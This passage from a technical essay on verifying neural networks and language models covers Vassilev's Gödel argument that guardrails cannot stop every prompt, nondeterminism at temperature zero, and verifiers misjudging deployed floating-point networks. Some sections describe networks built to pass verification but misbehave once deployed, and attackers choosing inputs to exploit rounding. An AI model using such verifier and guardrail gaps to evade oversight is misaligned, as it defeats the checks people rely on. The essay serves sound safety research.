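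With a real vocabulary, the table is too large to fill in. For 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, there are about 2.5 billion beginnings and as many endings, so the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Filling in each entry takes one run of the network, yet the automaton's accuracy is guaranteed only for strings of up to two tokens, which could be tested directly in about 2.5 billion runs. Unless someone can fill in the table from a sample, extracting the automaton takes more computation than the exhaustive search it is meant to replace. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with θ, and they have not yet tried the method on a real transformer.

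### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues more broadly in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Guardrails here are the filters, rules and classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with forbidden requests. In NIST's announcement (2026), he adds that nobody should expect to patch a language model once and have it stay secure for ever.

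The argument extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) uses Gregory Chaitin's version, which concerns a program, called a checker, that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof.

Vassilev first shows that a policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding a harmless opening. Given a number n, for each blocked prompt x, let T(x) be the statement "every program that prints x is more than n bits long". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so T(x) is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

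A program can search through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, print the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T(x), and then stop. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, so the whole program is shorter than n bits if n is large enough. If it printed an x, T(x) would be false, because a program shorter than n bits would have printed x. But the checker accepts only true statements, so the program never prints anything. The checker therefore accepts no proof of T(x) for any blocked prompt x, even though T(x) is true for infinitely many of them.

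Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy does not follow. T(x) is about how far someone could compress x, and a filter can block a prompt without determining this. Every x in the argument is, by definition, a prompt that the policy blocks. The search program must also be able to list the blocked prompts, so the proof requires a mechanical way of identifying them.

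A filter that rejects every prompt is finite and blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it. The checker cannot prove every true statement about program length, yet no prompt gets through. Such a filter is useless, but it shows that the claim needs at least one more condition, namely that the guardrails let useful requests through.

Vassilev also gives a version for real models, whose context windows are finite. He points out that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts. But one rule can cover any number of prompts, as a ban on a single word does. If the number of prompts is finite, a complete list of the unacceptable ones would be a perfect finite guardrail. The list would be too long to use in practice, but that limit doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

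The argument does not affect narrow properties. A program that searches a text for banned strings always finishes with the right answer, so it can block every output that contains one, whatever the prompt was. A verifier can prove local robustness without any information about the shortest program that prints an image. Gödel's theorem also applies to the logic the seL4 team used for their proof, but they were still able to finish it.

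Rice's theorem supports a more limited version of Vassilev's conclusion. Suppose a policy forbids prompts containing programs that would delete files. No filter can always reach a decision while blocking every program that would delete files and allowing all the others. A filter can still be safe if it blocks every program it cannot prove harmless, but it will then turn away some legitimate users. Without a formal definition of "harmful", nobody can prove that a filter against harmful requests is perfect or that a perfect one is impossible.

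Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the proof. According to NIST, he recommends that developers use red teams to look for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever the teams find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Experience supports this advice better than Gödel's theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which most attacks on AI agents failed, but persistent attackers eventually got past nearly every agent.

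## What fixed seeds and zero temperature do and do not settle

A language model often picks its tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers often fix the random seed or set the temperature to zero, and either setting can help them repeat a run, though less reliably than they tend to expect. Proving that every run has some property does not require repeatable runs, so randomness does not by itself rule out a proof, although many people conclude that it does.

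### How a language model picks a token

Before applying softmax, the software divides every logit by the temperature, T, which controls how strongly the result favours the highest logits. The probability of token i becomes

e^(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j.

Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the three powers of e are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They add up to 11.107, so A has a probability of 7.389/11.107 = 0.665. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities but not the logits.

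| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software handles this setting separately and picks the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding, and in the example it picks A every time. If two tokens tie, the software typically picks the one listed first, so the choice is still not random.

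At temperatures above zero, the software draws a number u between 0 and 1. At T = 1, it picks A if u is below 0.665, B if u is between 0.665 and 0.910, and C otherwise, so a draw of 0.7 gives B. At T = 0.5, the same draw gives A, because A's range now extends to 0.867.

The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an ordinary program whose outputs look random but follow entirely from a starting number, the seed. If the weights, decoding settings and details of the arithmetic stay the same, the prompt and the seed therefore determine the output. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a computer simulation of a random process, which gives the same result every time it runs with the same seed. On a real server, however, the details of the arithmetic often change between runs.

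### Eighty answers at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. The company gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight continued with "New York City".

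The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, each addition gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, so the total is 1000. If it adds them in pairs, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. The order of addition can therefore change the result, and a language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single value.

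When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit. Many engineers had blamed differences between runs on the processor's parallel cores, because the order of addition is unpredictable if each core adds its result to a total when it finishes. The lab points out that language models rarely add numbers this way when they generate text.

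The order of addition depends instead on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers and a processor with two cores. If the row arrives alone, adding it from left to right would leave one core idle, so the software splits the row into two pairs and each core adds one. If four rows arrive together, both cores have enough work without splitting, so the software adds each row from left to right. With the numbers above, the same row gives 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

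The server as a whole is still deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same set of answers. But each user controls only one of those requests and can't see the others, so from a user's point of view the answer varies with the load on the server. This would also happen on a server without graphics processors.

Batch size explains most, but not all, of the variation. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt on its own several times at temperature zero on an NVIDIA H100 processor. The answers still differed because one of NVIDIA's standard routines for computing attention was not repeatable. At the 280th token, one logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to change which token ranked first. When they turned the routine off, every run matched exactly.

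### How far the results move

Rounding can change a logit by 0.125 because language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much benchmark scores varied when they ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. With only 30 problems, each answer is worth 3.3 points, so a few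 changed answers account for the variation in accuracy. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. Models that did not write out long chains of reasoning varied less because they had fewer tokens at which to diverge.

Where two answers diverged, the top tokens were often almost tied. In one example, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. A second run on the same text gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and each run then continued from a different text.

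More precise arithmetic makes such reversals rarer. On the 500 problems, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32, a 32-bit format. FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each multiplication. This uses 34% less memory than using FP32 throughout, and it kept divergence below 3.4%. Neither method can guarantee identical answers, because the results still depend on the order of operations.

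Rounding affects random sampling too. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times alongside other requests and recorded the token probabilities rather than the text. They used four models on four kinds of processor, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. This pattern was much the same on all four kinds of processor. Larger batches caused more variation, but models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters varied by similar amounts.

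The softmax formula explains this pattern. Suppose there are two tokens and the first has probability p. If the gap between their logits changes by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.125, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.031, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001. Even with a fixed seed, such a change can alter which token is picked. If the draw is 0.7 and the first token's probability falls from 0.71 to 0.69, the software picks the second token instead of the first.

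### Making inference repeatable

The most direct remedy is *batch invariance*, which means a request gets bit-identical results whatever other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the programs that do the model's arithmetic on the graphics processor, so that they always add numbers in the same order. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

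Always using the same order prevents the software from choosing the fastest order for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best batch-invariant version, a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, the organisation's widely used serving software. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

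SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which makes sampling repeatable above temperature zero. It adds a pseudo-random number, computed from the seed, to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The added numbers follow a distribution that gives each token exactly its softmax probability of being picked, so answers still vary from seed to seed as they should.

Later work has reduced the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could cut a server's throughput by 56%, because the whole batch had to go through the slower kernels. It proposes generating text with the fast kernels, checking it against a repeatable calculation, and redoing any tokens that differ. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels for most operations and control the batch size instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates the answer in a batch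 padded to a constant size with dummy requests. It handled 15% to 324% more traffic than batch-invariant kernels did. Qi and colleagues similarly fix the batch layout but process several prompts together. One version of their method added less than 1% to the running time of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

All of these guarantees assume that the hardware, software versions and number format stay the same. Zhao and colleagues say that theirs does not extend to other processors. A provider who moves a model to newer hardware may therefore change its answers at temperature zero, even if the weights stay the same.

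Some deterministic modes also guarantee less than their name suggests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. Besides the batch, they varied whether the server processed a long prompt in one piece or several, whether it read a passage as part of the prompt or generated it token by token, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups produced identical logits every time. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced some mismatches in every category. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug given the mode's intended use, and a tiny change in a logit usually leaves the next token the same. But an engineer who needs to replay a request exactly may not be able to rely on these modes.

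Qin and colleagues responded by formally verifying a server. They define determinism for a fixed model, hardware and software. If two requests have the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, their logits and tokens must be identical in any two executions, up to the end of the shorter answer. This must hold for every possible batch, schedule and state of the cache, which is the server's store of intermediate results.

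The first part of the proof uses Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to show that every entry in the cache equals the value the server would get by recomputing it from the text alone. This invariant holds when the server starts, and every step preserves it, so a reused result can't alter an answer. The second part uses an SMT solver to show that the kernels carry out the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch. The compiler for the kernels remains unverified. The server also passed all 5,488 of the team's tests. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than either program's ordinary modes.

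This is formal verification of a language-model server in the full sense, but determinism implies little about behaviour. Qin and colleagues note that their definition does not specify functional correctness. A server that ignored the prompt and always returned the same logits would satisfy it.

### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that developers should not aim for identical outputs at all. In their view, a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a single repeatable answer hides the rest of it. They are especially concerned about safety tests. In the three-token example, suppose C begins a harmful answer. At temperature 1, users would get it 9% of the time, but a tester using greedy decoding would never see it, even in 1,000 runs, because every run would give A.

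They distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means that every run gives the same bits. Distributional reproducibility means that the proportions of different answers stay the same. Semantic stability means that the wording may vary but the meaning and safety of the answer do not. They think the last two matter more.

Greedy decoding can also make a model worse at its task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the model DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of a set of software faults at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero, using the same tools. Another model, Devstral 2, did equally well at temperatures 0.2 and zero.

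These are good reasons not to judge a model by its greedy answers alone. They are weaker objections to batch-invariant kernels, which can be used at any temperature. A tester can send SGLang the same prompt with 1,000 different seeds, see the harmful answer in about 90 cases, and replay any of them exactly. Without repeatable arithmetic, the tester would still see about 90 but might not be able to reproduce a particular one.

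### Why randomness does not prevent a proof

Researchers have long verified programs whose behaviour is not fixed in advance, by proving that a property holds for every choice the program could make. The seL4 proof allows for anything a user program might do, GPUVerify allows for any values that other threads leave in memory, and Qin and colleagues' proof allows for any batch.

Programs that make random choices can also be proved correct. If the binary-search step chose its position m at random between lo and hi, the postcondition lo ≤ m ≤ hi would still hold for every draw, and the proof would not require knowing the seed. A common sorting method picks a random element at each step and divides the rest into smaller and larger ones. The choice affects how long the method takes, but the list ends up sorted whichever element it picks.

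A program can therefore be provably correct without being predictable, and repeatability doesn't guarantee correctness. For example, Bollig's second network looks as though it returns the larger of its inputs, but for (−100, −100) it returns 0.07 instead of −100 on every run with the same arithmetic.

Repeatability also lets a developer who has recorded the prompt and the seed reproduce a failure and test whether a fix works. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, draws a parallel with reproducible builds, which let anyone recompile a program from its source code and check that the result matches the published version bit for bit. A match shows that the published program came from that source, but the source may still contain bugs. Similarly, someone who replays a logged request can confirm which answer a model gave, but must still judge whether the answer was acceptable.

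### One run, every seed, every prompt

Let F(p, s) be the text a model produces from prompt p with seed s, assuming the arithmetic is fixed, and let w be a string the text must not contain. "The model doesn't output w" can mean several things.

| Claim | Precise form | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| One run | F(p₀, s₀) does not contain w | Running the model once |
| One prompt, every seed | For every s, F(p₀, s) does not contain w | Covering every possible draw |
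| Every prompt, one seed | For every p, F(p, s₀) does not contain w | Covering every possible prompt |
| Every prompt, every seed | For every p and s, F(p, s) does not contain w | Covering both |
| Probability | For a random s, F(p₀, s) contains w with probability at most δ | Calculating the probability, or bounding it from samples |

Fixing the seed makes the first claim easy to check but does not settle the others. If a provider used the same seed s₀ for every customer, only the third claim would matter. The provider would still need a proof that covers every prompt, because changing one word of a prompt changes the logits, and the same sequence of draws can then produce entirely different tokens.

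The fourth claim is the kind that formal verification usually aims to prove, but ordinary sampling makes it false. At any temperature above zero, softmax gives every token a positive probability, because e raised to any power is positive. The probability that the model starts its answer with w is the product of the probabilities of each token in w, so it is also positive. If w has ten tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, the product is 10⁻⁶⁰, which is negligible but not the zero that "never" requires. This holds for any finite weights, so no amount of training can make the claim true.

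Strictly, the argument applies to the mathematical model of sampling, in which u can be any number between 0 and 1. A real generator with a 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ seeds and can give at most that many answers to one prompt. If w has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, almost certainly no seed produces it. Extremely small probabilities can also round to zero. But this protection is a side effect of the software, and it depends on the prompt. If a user asks the model to repeat w, the probability of w may be close to 1.

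Many systems limit which tokens can be drawn. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. With k = 2 and T = 1, the example's probabilities become 0.731 for A, 0.269 for B and 0 for C. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, this also leaves A and B, since their original probabilities add up to 0.910.

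"C never comes next" is then true for every seed, but only for this prompt. C might be the most likely token after another prompt. To prove that C never appears, a verifier would have to show that C stays outside the chosen set after every possible text, which depends on the model's weights. Software around the model can avoid this problem by always setting a banned token's probability to zero, whatever its logit.

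Greedy decoding removes the obstacle of positive probabilities without any such software. Token t never appears if, after every text c that the model could be reading,

z_t(c) < the highest logit among the other tokens.

This has the same form as the ACAS Xu property that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score. It may be true or false depending on the weights, so it is sensible to try to prove it. Proving it for "every text c" is difficult because there are far too many texts to try them all, and a large language model is far beyond what current verifiers can analyse.

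Such a proof would not require a batch-invariant server. If token t's logit is always below the highest logit by more than rounding could change the gap, greedy decoding will not pick t in any batch. The texts may still differ from run to run, since rounding can change which of the other tokens ranks first, but none will contain t.

The claim about probability is the natural one for a system that samples. Testers can compute the probability of a single token from the logits. In the example, C comes next with probability 0.090 at temperature 1, whatever the seed. For a whole answer, adding up every path that leads to w usually takes too much computation, so testers estimate the probability from samples and then need a statistical argument to bound it. A small probability for one prompt does not imply a small probability for other prompts.

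### Agents

An agent's output is a series of actions, so a changed token can matter more than it does in a chat. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a model to call a function in another program. When they changed only the other requests processed in the same batch, the model made a different call for two of the 188.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how such differences affect scores. They ran three models, each with two sets of tools and at two temperatures, on 500 software faults from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not help, as one agent's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% and another's varied more than it did at 0.6. Repeated runs of the same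 task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions.

An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time. DeepSWE-preview, at temperature 1 and using the tools it was trained with, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. Over five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

Overall scores can hide much of this variation. *ReFold* (2026) describes seven agent configurations that each attempted the same 50 tasks twice at temperature zero. One solved 38 tasks the first time and 37 the second, but the second time it failed three tasks it had previously solved and solved two it had previously failed. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model repeated them at temperature zero.

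These experiments do not show how much of the variation comes from the model, because the agents' surroundings can change too. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving agents ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email account, which always return the same output for the same input. Any difference between runs must then come from the model.

A real agent has no such arrangement. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of an agent that handles refunds and list the layers at which two runs can diverge. The table applies their list to that example.

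| Source of variation | Example | What would hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of token | The model asks the customer a question instead of looking up the order | A seed |
| The model's arithmetic | Other requests in the batch reverse a near-tie | Repeatable inference on the same hardware |
| The text the model reads | A search returns a different refund policy | A saved copy of the full text |
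| The software around the model | A timeout causes a second attempt | The same software version and controlled timing |
| Tools and surroundings | The order has shipped since the last run | Recorded results from every tool |

A seed controls only the first row. It can't keep a web page or a database from changing, or another service from failing to respond. Once one of these returns something different, the model's input changes, and the next call no longer repeats the earlier one.

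Engineers can replay an agent's whole run, for example to find out why it approved a refund, if they record everything its tools return and use the same seed and repeatable arithmetic. But a recording, like a seed, covers only one case. A proof that the agent never approves a refund above some limit has to hold for every prompt, every seed and everything the tools might return, including web pages that nobody has written yet. The proof could allow any tool output, as the seL4 proof allows any user program, but it would then have to cover pages written specifically to make the agent break the rule.

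## Whether the proof covers the network that actually runs

The proof that m = (lo + hi) / 2 lies between lo and hi is valid for whole numbers of any size, but the program can fail on a machine that stores them in 32 bits. Most neural-network verifiers have a similar limitation, because they analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network in use rounds its results and adds numbers in an order that depends on hardware and software. Verifiers can also have bugs, so a reported proof can be wrong even for a network with exact arithmetic.

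### Two networks with the same weights

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the *theoretical* network from the *deployed* network. The theoretical network, f(x; θ), applies the weights θ to the input x with exact arithmetic. The deployed network, r(x; θ, E), does the same calculation in an environment E, which includes the number format, rounding rule, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order can change from run to run, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs with nonzero probability.

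To state robustness around an input x₀, they let the outputs be the margins by which the score for x₀'s label exceeds each of the other scores. The usual claim is

for every x within ε of x₀, f(x; θ) ≥ 0.

The claim a user needs is

for every x within ε of x₀ that the machine can store, and every z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0.

A verifier is theoretically sound if it never certifies a false claim about the network as computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if it never certifies a false claim about the network as deployed.

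The two networks can give different results for even a short sum, such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The exact answer is 1. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can store only even numbers. It rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the machine does the subtraction first.

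### When interval bounds miss the deployed result

Verifiers that account for their own rounding errors round the lower limit down and the upper limit up at each step, so the interval always contains the exact answer. Szász and colleagues asked when the interval also contains the answer that the deployed network computes. They studied sums of fixed numbers because every network contains sums, so any problem found there will also affect networks.

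Their first proposition is that the interval contains the deployed result if the deployed network always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and number format. If the order can vary, the lower limit still holds if the verifier uses the order that gives the lowest deployed result, and the upper limit holds if it uses the order that gives the highest.

According to the second proposition, the verifier cannot rely on an arbitrary order of addition. In any environment that allows every order, there are inputs and an order for which the verifier's interval misses a result that the deployed network can produce. Suppose a verifier for the three-digit computer from the discussion of batch size adds 4, 4, 4 and 1000 in that order. It gets exactly 12, then 1012, which it widens to the interval from 1010 to 1020. This interval contains the exact total, but a deployed network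 that starts with 1000 rounds 1004 back to 1000 three times and returns 1000, which is outside it. If the verifier had also started with 1000, its interval would have run from 1000 to 1030 and covered both results.

Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest before adding them, whether by value or by absolute value, does not always give the lowest result. They suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is. For a sum of fixed numbers, CROWN and similar methods reduce to interval arithmetic, so the same limits apply to them.

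### Tests on eight verifiers

Szász and colleagues also showed that someone can build a network that behaves differently once deployed. They altered a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision but 0.11% in single precision. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, labelled 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

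Szász and colleagues gave such networks to eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A verifier passed a test if it did not declare the network robust on any of the first 100 test images. All eight failed when the deployed network used a different precision from the verifier. Three further tests, each harder than the last, depended on the order of addition. All eight verifiers passed the easiest, only DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed the next, and none passed the hardest. The researchers attribute the passes on the middle test to luck, since their propositions show that these methods offer no guarantee.

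The hardest test, which is also the most debatable, used a network that never misbehaved in any of the eight environments in which the researchers ran it. These covered every combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. The researchers argue that a verifier should have caught the network anyway, because nobody can easily list every order in which a complex environment might add numbers. That is right for a proof meant to hold on any machine, but an engineer who knows that the server always adds in one harmless order could safely have trusted the proof.

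These networks were all deliberately altered, so the results matter most to someone who relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. But a verifier can also be wrong about a network that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained image classifiers to be robust and checked them with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. They ran the same networks with five of PyTorch's methods for computing a convolution, a standard operation on images. For some images that MIPVerify declared robust, a permitted change made the running network give a different label.

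Jia and Rinard found them by adjusting the brightness of ordinary images until the verifier only just declared the images robust. A further change of less than one ten-millionth in the brightness factor would have reversed the verdict. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to fall so close to the boundary, but an attacker who can choose the input can search for one that does.

### Counterexamples near the boundary

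The verification competition had the same problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation on the organisers' machine and once allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. The numbers of wrong answers in the regular track, including missing counterexamples, were as follows:

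| Tool | No tolerance | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. The tolerance raised the total from 62 to 495, because it made more counterexamples count as valid and these contradicted more of the claimed proofs. Some of those proofs may have been correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the question, since a property that holds exactly can fail once its limits are relaxed. One tool could then prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and the organisers might have to accept both answers.

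The organisers changed the rule for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed software environment, on an ordinary processor, and check the output against the specified property, such as y ≤ 0.6.

| Output in the reference run | Result for the counterexample | Effect on a tool that claimed a proof |
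|---|---|---|
| 0.60002 | Full points | Penalty |
| 0.59995 | Full points, because it is within 0.0001 of a violation | None |
| 0.5998 | Counts as wrong | None |

Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It prevents a tolerance from turning a true property into a false one, and it doesn't penalize a tool for small differences in rounding. But the reference run also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact values that many verifiers assume. Fixing the software versions makes the borderline decisions repeatable, but it doesn't make them correct for any other machine. Two tools can still earn full points for opposite answers, as the middle row shows.

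### Wrong verdicts in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the 2026 regular track. Agate gave 955, far more than any other tool, but its developer blames much of its poor performance on a last-minute bug that made it output invalid counterexamples. The sentence classifiers accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers and 54 of nnenum's 58. The published totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate how often a tool claimed to prove something untrue. They also leave out any false proof that no other tool contradicted.

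The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to close that gap. It contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so a verifier that skips part of its work is likely to report a false proof. It has 60 instances on two networks made of common operations.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
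| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

No tool proved more than 14 properties, which suggests that the other 46 are false. CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples, but it still behaved as a sound verifier should by leaving those 46 instances undecided. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer in the regular track on this benchmark, which the tool's developers had proposed.

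Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logical puzzles as networks, and its author knows in advance which half of them have a solution. SuperSimple got 14 of them wrong, its only wrong answers in the track. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers to judge the tools directly.

Developers can also test a verifier's intermediate calculations. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values at each stage lie within the bounds it has computed. A value outside those bounds reveals an error, but testing a finite sample cannot show that the bounds are right for every input.

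### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to replace floating-point numbers with *fixed-point* numbers, which are stored as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 is always 1012, provided no total exceeds the largest number the machine can store. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues note that this allows practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard also recommend networks that use coarser number formats like this.

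Quantizing a network changes the function it computes, so the developer has to measure its accuracy again and prove its properties for the quantized version. Each rounding operation is also a step function, which a verifier must handle in addition to the ReLUs. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić showed in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that exact verification of quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification refers to individual bits. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

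The verifier could instead output a proof that a much simpler program can check, as CompCert does for its register assignments. In the two-ReLU example, the verifier could record the impossible case together with the multipliers 0 and 2, and the checker would only have to confirm that these bring the bound on y down to 0. It would check every case this way, using exact fractions, and confirm that the cases cover all the inputs. Users would no longer have to trust the verifier's search, heuristics or rounding.

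The record grows with the number of cases, which can run to hundreds of thousands. Computing with exact fractions is also slower than with floating-point numbers. Ladner and colleagues set a longer-term goal of requiring proofs of this kind in the competition. Such a proof would have exposed a false verdict even when no other tool found a counterexample. But it would still normally be about the theoretical network, so it would not solve the problem Szász and colleagues describe.

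To cover the network that actually runs, an engineer can fix the environment and make the verifier follow it exactly. Szász and colleagues' first proposition then applies, and they expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this sort. Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of operations fixed but run somewhat slower. The verifier also has to reproduce those kernels' order and rounding, and the guarantee lapses when the operator changes the hardware or updates the software.

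A verifier could instead allow for the worst rounding error that any order might cause. On the three-digit computer, each addition that gives a total just above 1000 is off by at most 5. Three additions are therefore off by at most 15, and every order gives a result between 997 and 1027. This doesn't require finding the worst order, which is suspected to be NP-hard. But the bound is looser and grows with the number of additions, so the verifier could fail to prove a true property if its margin is small. Some fast convolution methods also do more than reorder a sum. Jia and Rinard thought that existing ways of tracking rounding error could extend to these methods, but that their effectiveness there remained to be studied.

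### Bugs outside the proofs of conventional software

Conventional verification has the same weakness, which is why the seL4 team publishes a list of what its proofs assume. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several machines). Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. They arose because assumptions behind the proofs were false, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

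Those assumptions concerned only a small fraction of the code that users had to trust, so Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for that fraction. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The assumption of exact arithmetic is harder to isolate, because it affects almost every operation in a network. But small rounding errors can reverse a verdict only where the margin is small. An engineer with a proof about the theoretical network can therefore look for the permitted inputs with the smallest margins and run the deployed network on those.

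## Statistical guarantees for systems that sample

At any temperature above zero, a language model gives every string a positive probability, so nobody can prove that it never produces a forbidden one. A developer can instead try to show that failures are rare:

P(failure) ≤ p,

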